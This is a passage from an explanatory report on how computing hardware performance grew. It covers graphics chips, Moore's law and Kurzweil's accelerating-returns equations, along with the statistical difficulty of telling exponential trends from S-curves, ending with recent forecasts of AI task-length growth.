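| Texture lookups per second | Tamasi, 1998 to 2007 | 1.9× | 13 months | 18 million-fold |
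| Pixels per second | Owens and colleagues, to 2005 | 1.7× | 16 months | 1 million-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | Tamasi, 1998 to 2007 | 1.6× | 18 months | 200,000-fold |
| Processor performance | Owens and colleagues, to 2005 | 1.4× | 25 months | 6,300-fold |

The last column shows that the higher rates cannot have lasted from 1980 to 2006. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Graphics Card Performance* describes a 2006 test in which a graphics card drew 2 million plain triangles 27 times a second, or 54 million a second. If drawing speed had grown 2.3-fold a year from the Iris 2000's 800 triangles a second in 1984, a 2006 card would have drawn about 72 billion a second.

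The actual gain from the Iris to the 2006 card in that test was 67,500-fold, or 66 per cent a year. From the CVD-1 it was 216-fold, or 25 per cent a year. Both figures are correct, but they compare different kinds of machine. The Iris was a commercial workstation with a weak depth test, the CVD-1 was a very expensive specialised machine, and the 2006 card was a consumer product.

No single series covers the whole period because both the hardware and the way makers measured it changed. Makers first counted plain triangles and later lit and textured ones, while the hardware went from cabinets of circuit boards to one chip. FLOPS don't provide a continuous series either, since the pixel stage of PC chips did no floating-point arithmetic until 2002. Tamasi's table has no FLOPS figure for the 1998 chip, so the growth rate labeled 1998 to 2007 must start from a later year. The only long comparison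 of arithmetic is between Clark's 5 million FLOPS and the GeForce 8800's hundreds of billions, and it compares a fixed-purpose set of chips with a programmable chip.

### Where "doubling every six months" came from

A doubling every six months is a fourfold gain every year, far above anything in the table. David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, wrote in 2002 that graphics was approaching this pace, in the abstract of a talk titled *How Long can Graphics Chips Exceed Moore's Law?* The Brown University slide and Bau both repeated the six-month doubling as fact. Owens and colleagues did too in 2005, treating it as equivalent to their own rates of 1.7 and 2.3, though it is much faster than either. In the 2007 version of their survey, they kept those rates but dropped the claim of a six-month doubling.

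The claim fits one measure, floating-point speed, for a short time. Nvidia's 2003 flagship reached 12 gigaflops by Tamasi's count, and Owens and colleagues measured 53 for its 2004 successor and 165 for the 2005 model, which is nearly fourfold growth a year. But the pixel stage had only just begun to use floating-point arithmetic, so the series started close to zero, and the 2003 chip performed poorly. The 8800, released more than a year after the 2005 model, was two to three times faster, depending on which operations are counted.

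Other estimates were lower. SPEC's *Graphics Faster Than Moore* reports that at a 2003 press conference the computer scientist John Hart showed graphics exceeding Moore's law by more than 40 per cent. That could mean growth of 1.6 to 2.2 times a year, depending on which version of Moore's law Hart used and what the 40 per cent applied to. Even the higher figure is barely half the yearly growth implied by the six-month claim.

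### Why graphics outran processors

Graphics chips and ordinary processors were made in the same kinds of factories with the same kinds of transistors. In the 2005 book chapter *Streaming Architectures and Technology Trends*, Owens estimated that each year a chip could hold about 50 per cent more transistors and each transistor ran 15 per cent faster. Together, these gains raised the amount of calculation a chip could do by 71 per cent a year, or about 125-fold in nine years.

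Texture lookup speed rose 384-fold between the Riva 128 of 1997 and the GeForce 8800 of 2006. Processor speed, growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, rose only about 21-fold over the same nine years. Processors sped up about a sixth as much as their technology improved, while graphics chips sped up three times as much as the technology did.

Processors fell short because they mostly run one sequence of instructions, in which each step may depend on the last. Their designers used many transistors to predict the next instruction and to store recent data. Drawing a picture has few such dependencies, since one pixel's colour does not affect its neighbour's. A chip with twice as many arithmetic units can therefore colour nearly twice as many pixels at once, and it can work on other pixels while one waits for data from memory.

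This advantage lasts as long as factories can keep fitting more transistors on a chip. It lets graphics chips improve as fast as manufacturing technology does, but no faster. Much of the extra threefold gain came from bigger chips. The Riva 128 measured 90 square millimetres and the GeForce 8800 measured 470. In 1999, according to the Japanese site PC Watch, the GeForce 256 had 23 million transistors and Intel's Pentium III had 28 million. By early 2006, ATI's largest graphics chip had 384 million and Intel's dual-core Pentium D had 230 million.

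Repeating that growth for another nine years would have required a chip of about 2,450 square millimetres, far larger than factories could print in one piece. Power was a more immediate limit. The GeForce 8800 typically used 150 watts, and Owens reported an industry forecast that chips with ordinary cooling would reach a limit of 198 watts by 2008. Dennard scaling, which had let smaller transistors run faster without extra heat, was failing in the same years.

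Graphics chips also got faster by moving work from software into dedicated circuits. A circuit that does only one job, such as finding the pixels inside a triangle, needs far fewer transistors than a programmable processor doing the same job. Rasterisation and texturing moved first, followed by transform and lighting in 1999. Each move gave a large, one-time jump in speed. Owens expected game physics and artificial intelligence to move next, which might speed up those tasks but not drawing triangles.

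Moving the whole pipeline onto one chip, which Owens dates to about 2000, was another one-time improvement. So was the GeForce 8800's unified design, which let every processor handle either vertices or pixels. Earlier chips had separate processors for each, and one group often sat idle while the other was overloaded. Tamasi illustrated the gain with a simple chip that scored 4 on a scene with heavy geometry and 8 on one with heavy shading. With unified processors, it scored 11 on both.

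Memory bandwidth limited improvements in graphics. According to Lindholm and Oberman, raw memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, or 2.0 counting data compression, which lets the same wires carry more pixels. Arithmetic speed grew faster still. According to Owens, Nvidia's flagship chip did 2 floating-point operations in 2002 for each number it could fetch from memory, and nearly 6 in 2004. By Nvidia's figures, the GeForce 8800 did about 22. Programmers could use the extra arithmetic only in calculations that needed little new data from memory.

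### Did the pictures improve as much?

A high-definition display has about 2 million pixels, less than seven times as many as the 640 by 480 screens of around 1979. Almost all the growth in throughput therefore went into doing more work for each pixel and drawing more frames per second.

By 2006, geometric detail was approaching the limit set by the size of the pixel. The test that year drew 2 million triangles, about one for every pixel of a high-definition screen. Tamasi quoted Alvy Ray Smith, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, as saying "Reality is 80 million polygons." Taken as a target for each frame, that is 40 times as many triangles as the test drew, but most of them would be hidden behind others or too small to see on their own. Animating them at 30 frames a second would also take a lot of computation, at 2.4 billion triangles a second.

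Light and materials offered more room for improvement. Brushed steel changes brightness with the viewing angle, which a chip limited to a fixed formula for shiny or dull surfaces cannot reproduce. Glaskowsky expected chip makers to shift their focus from polygon and pixel rates to richer models and textures, and predicted in 2000 that each pixel would soon take thousands of calculations. The GeForce 8800 could do more than 4,000 calculations for every pixel of a high-definition screen, 60 times a second. A thousandfold increase in arithmetic could therefore improve materials without changing the number of triangles or pixels.

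Bau doubted that players wanted more realistic graphics. In October 2006, just before the PlayStation 3 came out, he wrote that games had solved their graphics problem around the time of *Doom* (1993) and the Nintendo 64 (1996), and that they had lacked fun since then. More realism might even do harm, because characters that look almost human but move without human expression strike many people as eerie, an effect known as the uncanny valley. He pointed to Nintendo's Wii as a better use of engineers' time. It had less than twice the power of the company's 2001 console but let players swing the controller like a bat.

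Bau was relying on early reports about a console that few people had used, and whether a game is fun is a separate question from whether its graphics have improved. The uncanny valley could also be a reason to want more computing power, as Bau partly conceded when he wrote that convincing human emotion might take a few more teraflops. Graphics engineers had other uses for that power. In 2008, Tamasi's list of effects for the chips Nvidia hoped to build by 2013 included soft shadows, fluids and light that bounces from one surface to another.

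## Why did some people conclude that progress was accelerating and would continue?

Forecasters could extend long records of growth into the future, but the records didn't show why growth should continue. Kurzweil gave the fullest reason in his "law of accelerating returns", which he also expressed as equations. He argued that engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so better computers should bring faster progress. Other optimists expected growth to continue because the chip industry planned for it, or because customers bought more computing as its price fell.

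### Kurzweil's equations

The equations appear in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. In them, *V* is the computing speed that a dollar buys, *W* is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and the *c*s are constants. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He also assumes that the faster computers are, the faster knowledge grows:

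dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Because W grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, as W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and so does speed. Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative because inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, better chip wiring and better instruction scheduling each raise speed by their own factor.

So far the growth rate is constant. To make it rise, Kurzweil adds money. As computing becomes more useful, people spend more on it, so the resources *N* also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources as well as speed:

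dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The proportional growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. The solution, W = W₀exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)), is a double exponential, meaning one exponential in the exponent of another, and it curves upward even on a logarithmic chart.

Kurzweil fitted a curve of this kind to the calculations per second that $1,000 bought during the twentieth century. The table gives values from his formula and the doubling times they imply.

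| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 10^26 | 8 months |

He estimated that imitating a human brain takes 10^16 calculations per second, so $1,000 would buy enough computing to match one brain around 2023 and the whole human race around 2049. Acceleration has little effect on the earlier date. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, the curve would have reached 10^16 in 2026, only three years later. The later date would have moved back 17 years, to 2066.

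The fitted curve also conflicts with the equations behind it. Its growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century. The equations make the growth rate proportional to resources, so spending on computing should also have risen 3.4-fold per century. Kurzweil put that spending at about a trillion dollars a year, which implies nearly $300 billion a year a century earlier, before there was a computer industry. Actual spending rose far more than 3.4-fold, so extra money must have sped up progress much less than he assumed.

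### When each step takes more research

One explanation is that progress gets harder as it goes on. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this on Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the total research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment by the wages of highly educated workers to get an "effective number of researchers". That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

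The size of the increase depends on whose research is counted. The narrowest industry-wide measure gives a factor of 8 and the broadest a factor of 26. Counting only Intel gives a factor of 347, but that mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since it did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. If the data miss some early research, the true increase was smaller.

The same pressure was visible much earlier. Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, quotes Moore's 1979 calculation that the cost of designing a chip doubled every two years. Moore assumed that the cost of an engineer's time rose 10 per cent a year, which implies that the hours of work grew about 29 per cent a year.

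Kurzweil's equations can take this into account. Suppose that the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to resources divided by *W* raised to some power β, which measures how quickly progress gets harder:

dW/dt = cNW^(1−β)

Kurzweil's version is the case where β is zero. In the Moore's law data, research effort grew by 6.8 per cent a year and transistor counts by 35 per cent (continuously compounded, equivalent to the usual 41 per cent a year). Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.19, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before.

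When β is above zero and resources grow exponentially, knowledge settles into ordinary exponential growth at a rate of c₄/β, rather than growing double-exponentially. Spending has to keep rising to maintain that rate. If the industry had kept its research effort constant, growth in transistor counts would have fallen from 41 per cent a year to about 23 per cent within ten years.

Kurzweil could accept Bloom and colleagues' evidence on silicon chips, because he expected every technology to get harder to improve near its end. But they also studied the American economy as a whole, where new products constantly replace old ones, and found that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Economy-wide research productivity is a very different measure from calculations per dollar, though, so this result doesn't show what happens when computing moves to a new technology.

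### One technology after another

Kurzweil wrote in his 2001 essay that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, but he expected computing to keep growing without it. His chart of 49 machines covers five technologies, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 American census through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Each technology improved quickly until it reached its limits, and then the next one replaced it.

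In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) argued that progress should continue because the approaching end of one technology drives research into the next. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, then turned to transistors, which had a niche use in radios. He expected the sixth computing technology to be three-dimensional molecular computing, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, and said researchers were already working on it because everyone could see the limits of flat chips coming.

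Even under pressure to keep improving a technology, people may not find a successor to it. A series of S-curves adds up to steady exponential growth only if each new technology is ready when the old one slows and starts at about the level the old one has reached. The transistor met both conditions partly by luck, because it already existed when computer makers needed it. Disk drives were similarly lucky with the read heads of 1991 and 1997, but their growth still slowed after about 2003.

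Kurzweil's sample is also small, with only four changeovers between five technologies, and it comes from a field chosen because it had kept improving. Aircraft speeds rose too as one kind of engine replaced another, but they eventually leveled off.

### Roadmaps and customers

Many people in the chip industry gave a more practical reason for expecting growth, which was that companies planned for it. Mollick (2006) describes Moore's law as the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies use it to set production goals and confirm it by meeting them. Kurzweil quoted IBM's Randy Isaac, who called the law "a set of industry expectations and goals", but Kurzweil thought it had a deeper cause.

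Experts from around the world turned the goals into a formal document, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, whose 2001 edition looked ahead to 2016. With a shared schedule, each supplier knows what the others will need and when. Companies also priced their chips on the assumption that costs would fall. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, later a co-founder of Intel, promised to sell chips for much less than they then cost to make, and the practice spread.

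But companies pursue a target only while they can afford to. Tuomi shows that the speed ratings of Intel's processors stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982. Chip makers had expanded to meet customers' forecasts, but demand was only about a third of what was forecast. Intel cut a third of its workforce. It also stopped making the standard kind of memory chip, after declining to spend $400 million on factories for a new generation it had already developed.

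The target was also vague. According to Tuomi, the 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term processor forecasts on a doubling every three years. Over a decade, the first rate produces about a 100-fold gain and the second about a 10-fold gain. Mollick likewise found the praise for the law "curiously out of place" beside its record. Even if every company followed the roadmap, growth would accelerate only if the experts kept shortening the schedule. Otherwise it would be steady.

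One argument is that cheaper computing attracts more buyers, whose money pays for the research that makes computing cheaper still. Tuomi thought this got the history wrong, because buyers from outside the industry rescued it. Makers of digital clocks and calculators bought its chips first, and later demand came from computer manufacturers, the IBM PC in the mid-1980s and the internet in the mid-1990s. Falling prices did not automatically create any of these markets. Tuomi also cites the economist Gordon's suggestion that prices fell so fast because each extra unit of computing was worth less and less to buyers, which would make rapid price cuts a sign of weak demand.

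It is hard to measure how strongly demand responds to price. Quiggin had judged that a 1 per cent price cut raised purchases by slightly more than 1 per cent. When he republished his review as *Singularity review repost* (2012), a reader, JW Mason, pointed out that American statistics on the stock of computers could hardly give any other answer, because statisticians count a better computer as more computers. Between 2001 and 2011, the dollar value of the stock rose only 3 per cent, while its official quantity rose 133 per cent. The same adjustment lowers the measured price and raises the measured quantity, so the measured response is close to 1 whatever buyers do.

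### What faster hardware is good for

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the idea of a technological singularity, a change so deep that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. In a September talk, Vinge (2005) said that if hardware kept improving exponentially for a few more decades, the most important use of computers would be to produce machines, or people aided by machines, with more creativity and intellect than present-day humans. He considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but not a certain one.

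Vinge also described how it could fail to happen. The effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold gain in hardware would then add the same amount to what software could do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear progress in results. He listed signs to watch for, including failures of large software projects, hardware demand that lagged behind Moore's law, and software too poor to support radical hardware research. Software that poor would break Kurzweil's feedback loop. If knowledge grew with the logarithm of computing speed instead of in proportion to it, both would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

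Quiggin's example of weather forecasting supports the same conclusion. Some problems contain a part whose difficulty grows exponentially with its size. For example, a computer that tests every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices must check 2^n cases, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. In the repost, he argues that progress on such problems may be quick at first, while computers solve the easier parts, but is linear at best once only the exponential part remains.

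Economic growth would speed up if demand for computing kept growing faster than prices fell, and slow down if it grew more slowly. According to Quiggin's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), growth of around 3 per cent a year, as in recent decades, can continue only if demand stays close to the line between these two cases. Quiggin suggested that problems like weather forecasting might keep it there.

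He did not rule out the faster outcome. Technical progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent once digital methods took over around 1990, and a few years of such growth across the economy would make most forecasts useless. He thought even a small chance of that was worth planning for. Several readers thought he underestimated the change already under way. One pointed out that computers were used for almost no communication in 1985, but by 2005 people carried them around as phones.

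Quiggin countered with examples of ordinary services that computers had barely changed. A haircut took as long as it had a hundred years earlier. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach Australia, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's day. He wrote that believers in the singularity tend to reply that future technology will make such limits irrelevant, because people who can transmit their minds at the speed of light need not care about slow cars. That reply relies on the progress that is in dispute.

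### Kurzweil and Tuomi

Tuomi's argument was mainly about the data. Intel's processors went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, an average doubling time of about two years. If the count had doubled every 18 months, as in the popular version of Moore's law, it would have reached nearly 1.5 billion by 2000. Growth was also uneven. Transistor counts doubled roughly every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. They then jumped because Intel began putting large amounts of memory on the processor chip. Two versions of its Celeron processor, released a few months apart in 1998, had 7.5 million and 19 million transistors.

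Tuomi's price data support Kurzweil more than Tuomi recognised. He cites estimates that the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers fell by 18 per cent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 per cent from 1989 to 1994 and 41 per cent from 1994 to 1999. He converts these into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, all longer than the 18 months in the popular version of Moore's law. But those are the *doubling* times of something that rises by 18, 34 and 41 per cent a year. The correct halving times are about 42, 20 and 16 months. On these estimates, the price of computing was falling increasingly fast, and by the late 1990s it was halving in less than 18 months.

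Tuomi also cites work by the economist Pakes that puts the fall at about 17 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, or a halving every 45 months. The two estimates differ almost threefold, though they cover nearly the same years, because economists have no agreed way to adjust computer prices for improvements in quality.

Kurzweil replied by comparing his 1967 computer with a modern one, which showed how large the improvement was, a point Tuomi accepted. In the 2006 talk, Kurzweil counted 24 doublings in price-performance since his student days at MIT, a gain of about 17 million times. Over the 39 years from 1967, that averages one doubling every 19 or 20 months, much slower than the yearly doubling he claimed for the present.

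Tuomi and Kurzweil were testing different claims. Tuomi looked for a constant growth rate in transistor counts, processor speeds and prices, and didn't find one. Kurzweil claimed that the growth rate of calculations per dollar was rising, so a poor fit to a constant rate was not evidence against his claim. A growth rate that fell for long stretches would be evidence against it, and the growth rate of Intel's transistor counts did fall that way before the late-1990s jump.

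They also disagreed about causes. Tuomi compared true exponential growth to a bank account at fixed interest, which depends on nothing outside itself. Kurzweil's basic equations describe this kind of growth, in which more knowledge increases computing speed, which in turn increases knowledge. Tuomi, who wrote that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter," thought the chip industry had instead depended on a series of new markets it could not have counted on.

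### Is there a bend in the curve?

Kurzweil's case appealed to people partly because it suggested that the most dramatic growth was just beginning. *The Singularity Is Near* places computing at the "knee of the curve", with explosive growth soon to follow. His 2001 essay used the story of the inventor who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Computers had doubled in performance slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War, so Kurzweil placed them just into the second half of the board, where the emperor starts to have trouble. But computing has no fixed number of doublings, so it has no halfway point like the chessboard's.

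In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2006) argued that an exponential curve looks as if it is about to take off wherever the chart ends. He credited Philip Winston with demonstrating this by redrawing one curve with later and later end dates. The table does the same for a quantity that starts at 1 in 1976 and doubles every two years. Each chart runs from zero to its own final value, and the percentages show each point's height on the chart.

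| Year | Value | Chart ending 1986 | Chart ending 1996 | Chart ending 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 1986 | 32 | 100% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1996 | 1,024 | – | 100% | 3% |
| 2006 | 32,768 | – | – | 100% |

On a chart drawn in 1986, the curve seems to be shooting upward at the end. On a chart drawn in 1996, the curve is still almost flat along the bottom in 1986. Every chart has exactly the same shape, because the height *m* years before the end is always 2^(−*m*/2) times the final height. The curve always passes a tenth of its final height 6.6 years before the end, so a viewer would have put the bend in 1979 on the 1986 chart, in 1989 on the 1996 chart and in 1999 on the 2006 chart.

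The growth rate matters as well as the shape of the curve. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the example of a savings account paying 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but he argued that its consequences do not. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, also three doublings, and it changed the world. This is a fair defence, but it places the bend in the effects on society instead of in the curve itself. To find that bend, we would need to know how much computing a particular change requires, and we can't work that out from the mathematics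 of growth.

Kelly's argument works only against an ordinary exponential, but Kurzweil claimed a double exponential, whose shape changes over time. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, the last tenfold gain before 1950 took nearly eight years, and the last before 2000 took about four. If the fit is right, growth was faster in 2000 than in 1950, though even this curve has no single turning point.

They also argued over a chart of major events in biological and human history, which Kurzweil had stopped some decades short of the present. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the chart's straight line, which suggested that the singularity was already happening. Kurzweil called the extension invalid because the chart's time axis was also logarithmic. He said a straight line can be extended only when the time axis is linear and the quantity's axis is logarithmic. Even then, he added, the forecaster has to check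 that the technologies needed to sustain the trend are available and will not run out.

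## How are hardware trends extrapolated, and why is it hard to do reliably?

Forecasters usually extrapolate a hardware trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past figures and extending it into later years. But several quite different curves can fit the same figures, and even when the straight line is right on average, a forecast 14 years ahead can easily be off by a factor of four or more.

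### Fitting a line to logarithms

Personal computer disks held 5 megabytes in 1980 and 750 gigabytes in 2006. The natural logarithm of capacity in megabytes rose from 1.61 to 13.53, an average of 0.458 a year, which is growth of 58 per cent a year. A straight line through these two points, extended to 2020, reaches 19.95, giving a forecast of about 460 terabytes.

With more than two points, a forecaster picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances as small as possible. The equation is

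log y(t) = α + βt + ε(t)

where *y* is the quantity, α sets the height of the line, β is its slope, and ε is the distance of each year's figure from it. Because the distances are in logarithms, a 20 per cent miss counts the same in 1980 as in 2006. On the raw numbers, the last few years would decide almost everything.

Nagy and colleagues list four assumptions behind this method. The first is that the underlying trend is a straight line, so growth is steady. The second is that each year's distance from the line is independent of the next year's. The third is that the scatter, in percentage terms, is as wide at the start of the record as at the end. The fourth is that the distances from the line follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones rare.

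The first two assumptions failed in the data that Nagy and colleagues examined. Data points from neighbouring years tend to fall on the same side of the trend line. A better read head, for example, keeps disk density above the line for several years. Ten high points in a row may therefore reflect one invention, and a forecaster who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be too confident about the slope.

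### Four curves through the same points

Nagy and colleagues provide the best statistical support for the claim that computing accelerated, using data from a collection that Heebyung Koh and the MIT engineer Christopher Magee published in 2006. The collection tracks how much information fits in a given volume, how fast a cable carries it, and how many calculations a machine does per second, each measured with and without regard to cost. The storage series runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, and the calculation series from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Prices are in 2004 dollars.

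Each series contains only record-setting points, meaning machines that beat everything before them. Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms and reported a constant growth rate for each measure. Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve to the same points:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The shape parameter λ determines how the curve bends. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If λ is negative, growth is superexponential, and the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years every year. For example, if λ is −0.1 and a quantity now doubles every two years, its doubling time would fall to 1.3 years after one decade and 0.6 years after two. After 29 years the doubling time would reach zero and the formula would give infinity.

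Testing for steady growth then means checking whether the data are compatible with a λ of zero. Nagy and colleagues also allowed the errors in neighbouring years to be correlated, which makes it harder to mistake a run of good years for a change of trend. The estimate of λ was still negative and statistically significant in all six series. Each curve also implied a year in which performance would become infinite, but those dates were too uncertain to be useful.

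Nagy and colleagues then compared four curves on each series: the plain exponential, the flexible curve above, two exponentials joined at a breakpoint, and Kurzweil's double exponential. All four stayed close together over the years with data but diverged widely when extended a few decades.

Nagy and colleagues compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves when a curve makes the data more likely and worsens with each adjustable number in the curve. The two-piece curve has two more adjustable numbers than the plain exponential, so it scores better only if it makes the data more than *n* times as likely, where *n* is the number of data points. The two-piece curve scored better than the flexible curve on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the flexible curve on four. The differences among these three were too small to identify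 the best one, but the plain exponential was clearly worse.

The choice matters because the surviving curves imply different futures. On the two-piece curve, growth sped up once and has been steady since. On the double exponential, growth keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite. On the flexible curve, it reaches infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of feedback in AI development, also shows that a rising growth rate need not lead to infinity at a finite date.

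Nagy and colleagues also described how such curves might arise if each new record requires many separate steps and is set when the last one is done. The finishing time then follows one of three standard probability distributions. Combined with some assumptions about cost, these produce superexponential, exponential or slower-than-exponential growth, depending on the sign of λ. The mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect acceleration.

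They doubted that their own curves would forecast well. They thought the two-piece curve would probably predict badly because a trend that has changed once can change again. Practical limits could also stop growth long before the flexible curve reached infinity. They cited the investor Steve Jurvetson's estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years, which would multiply it about 400-fold in 26 years.

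### When an S-curve looks like an exponential

None of the four curves levels off. Adding a logistic curve, which does, makes the problem worse because it starts out very close to an exponential. When it has reached a fraction *f* of its ceiling, it is exactly that fraction below the exponential, so at 1 per cent of the ceiling the gap is 1 per cent.

The table follows a logistic curve that initially grows at 55 per cent a year, about as fast as disk capacity grew between 1980 and 2006.

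| Share of ceiling | Years since reaching 1% | Yearly growth at that point | Exponential forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 54% | 1.01× |
| 10% | 5.5 | 48% | 1.11× |
| 25% | 8.0 | 39% | 1.33× |
| 50% | 10.5 | 24% | 2× |
| 90% | 15.5 | 4.5% | 10× |
| 99% | 21.0 | 0.4% | 100× |

At 1 per cent of its ceiling, the technology is ten and a half years from its midpoint, but it is only about 1 per cent below an exponential trend. Real data are far too noisy to show so small a gap. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured the scatter in the yearly change of hard disk prices at 0.32 in logarithms, so a typical year left the price about 38 per cent above or 27 per cent below what the trend implied. Noise on that scale could hide even the 10 per cent gap five and a half years later.

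Even a visible slowdown is hard to interpret. Disk density was growing by about 40 per cent a year in 2006, the same rate as this curve at a quarter of its ceiling, two and a half years before its midpoint. But density had grown by only 25 per cent a year between 1971 and 1991 and then sped up. A forecaster in 2006 could have read the slowdown as the top of an S-curve or as a pause before the next invention.

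Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why it is hard to predict the ceiling of an S-curve from early data. Early data reveal a lot about the starting growth rate but almost nothing about the ceiling, while data from past the midpoint fix the ceiling but add little about the starting rate. They also describe S-curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling, so even unlimited, perfectly accurate data from before that point could not reveal the ceiling. Assuming a logistic shape does produce an estimate of the ceiling, but the confidence in that estimate comes from the assumption.

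*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) similarly found that, for true logistic growth, estimating the ceiling from early and middle data was possible in principle but left an extremely wide range of plausible values.

Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted S-curves tend to put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint moved later as the forecast date did, until the actual midpoint arrived. Forecasts of "peak oil" repeatedly predicted an imminent decline while world production kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted that Covid-19 would peak that October, with about 14 million infections in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

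Forecasts of Moore's law could have gone wrong in the same way. According to *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008), an S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted to Moore's original data levels off below 10,000 components per chip, while chips had by then reached about a billion. A cautious forecaster who assumed that every technology follows an S-curve would have been wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

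Magee thought Moore had been lucky in his choice of technology as well as his curve. Chips improved tenfold in three and a half years, so the trend was visible almost at once, whereas an engineer working on batteries or turbines would have needed about 40 years to see as much change. Magee also doubted that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, because more than 40 other long records showed roughly exponential progress, at rates from about 1 to 45 per cent a year, that nobody had predicted. This is good evidence that steady growth doesn't require a prophecy, but it doesn't show that the chip industry's planning made no difference.

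Researchers are now having the same argument about artificial intelligence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research group METR, tracked the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. An exponential curve fitted the data very well. The paper acknowledged that the early part of a logistic curve looks much the same, and that nobody could predict when a plateau might come without signs of levelling off.

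Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and put its midpoint in June 2025. Their curve had a squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the raw task lengths, which gives the latest models the most weight, while METR fitted the logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair and that data alone could not rule out either curve.

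They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. If ability is the product of several components, each following its own S-curve, the total grows exponentially while all of them are rising. Unless someone keeps adding new components, growth slows each time one levels off and stops when the last one does. In Kurzweil's chain of technologies, by contrast, each new S-curve takes over from the last at full speed.

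Their fuller model matched METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. But METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than before. The S-curve model had predicted a slowdown too early, just as peak-oil forecasts had predicted a peak in oil production too early.

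Failing to find a plateau does not show which curve the data follow. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's records, found that four shapes, including one that levels off, fitted equally well but gave different forecasts. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) compared two curves in a toy simulation of mathematical discovery. A curve with a ceiling fitted the full record better than a simpler curve without one. But when the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 100 steps, the simpler curve predicted the next 400 more accurately in all five runs.

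### How large the errors are

Farmer and Lafond took a more modest approach. They assumed that a technology's cost falls at a steady average rate and worked out how far a forecast based on that assumption is likely to miss. They describe the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation σ. For hard disks, over a 20-year record, μ was −0.58 and σ was 0.32, so the price of storage fell by 44 per cent in an average year, and typically by between 23 and 59 per cent.

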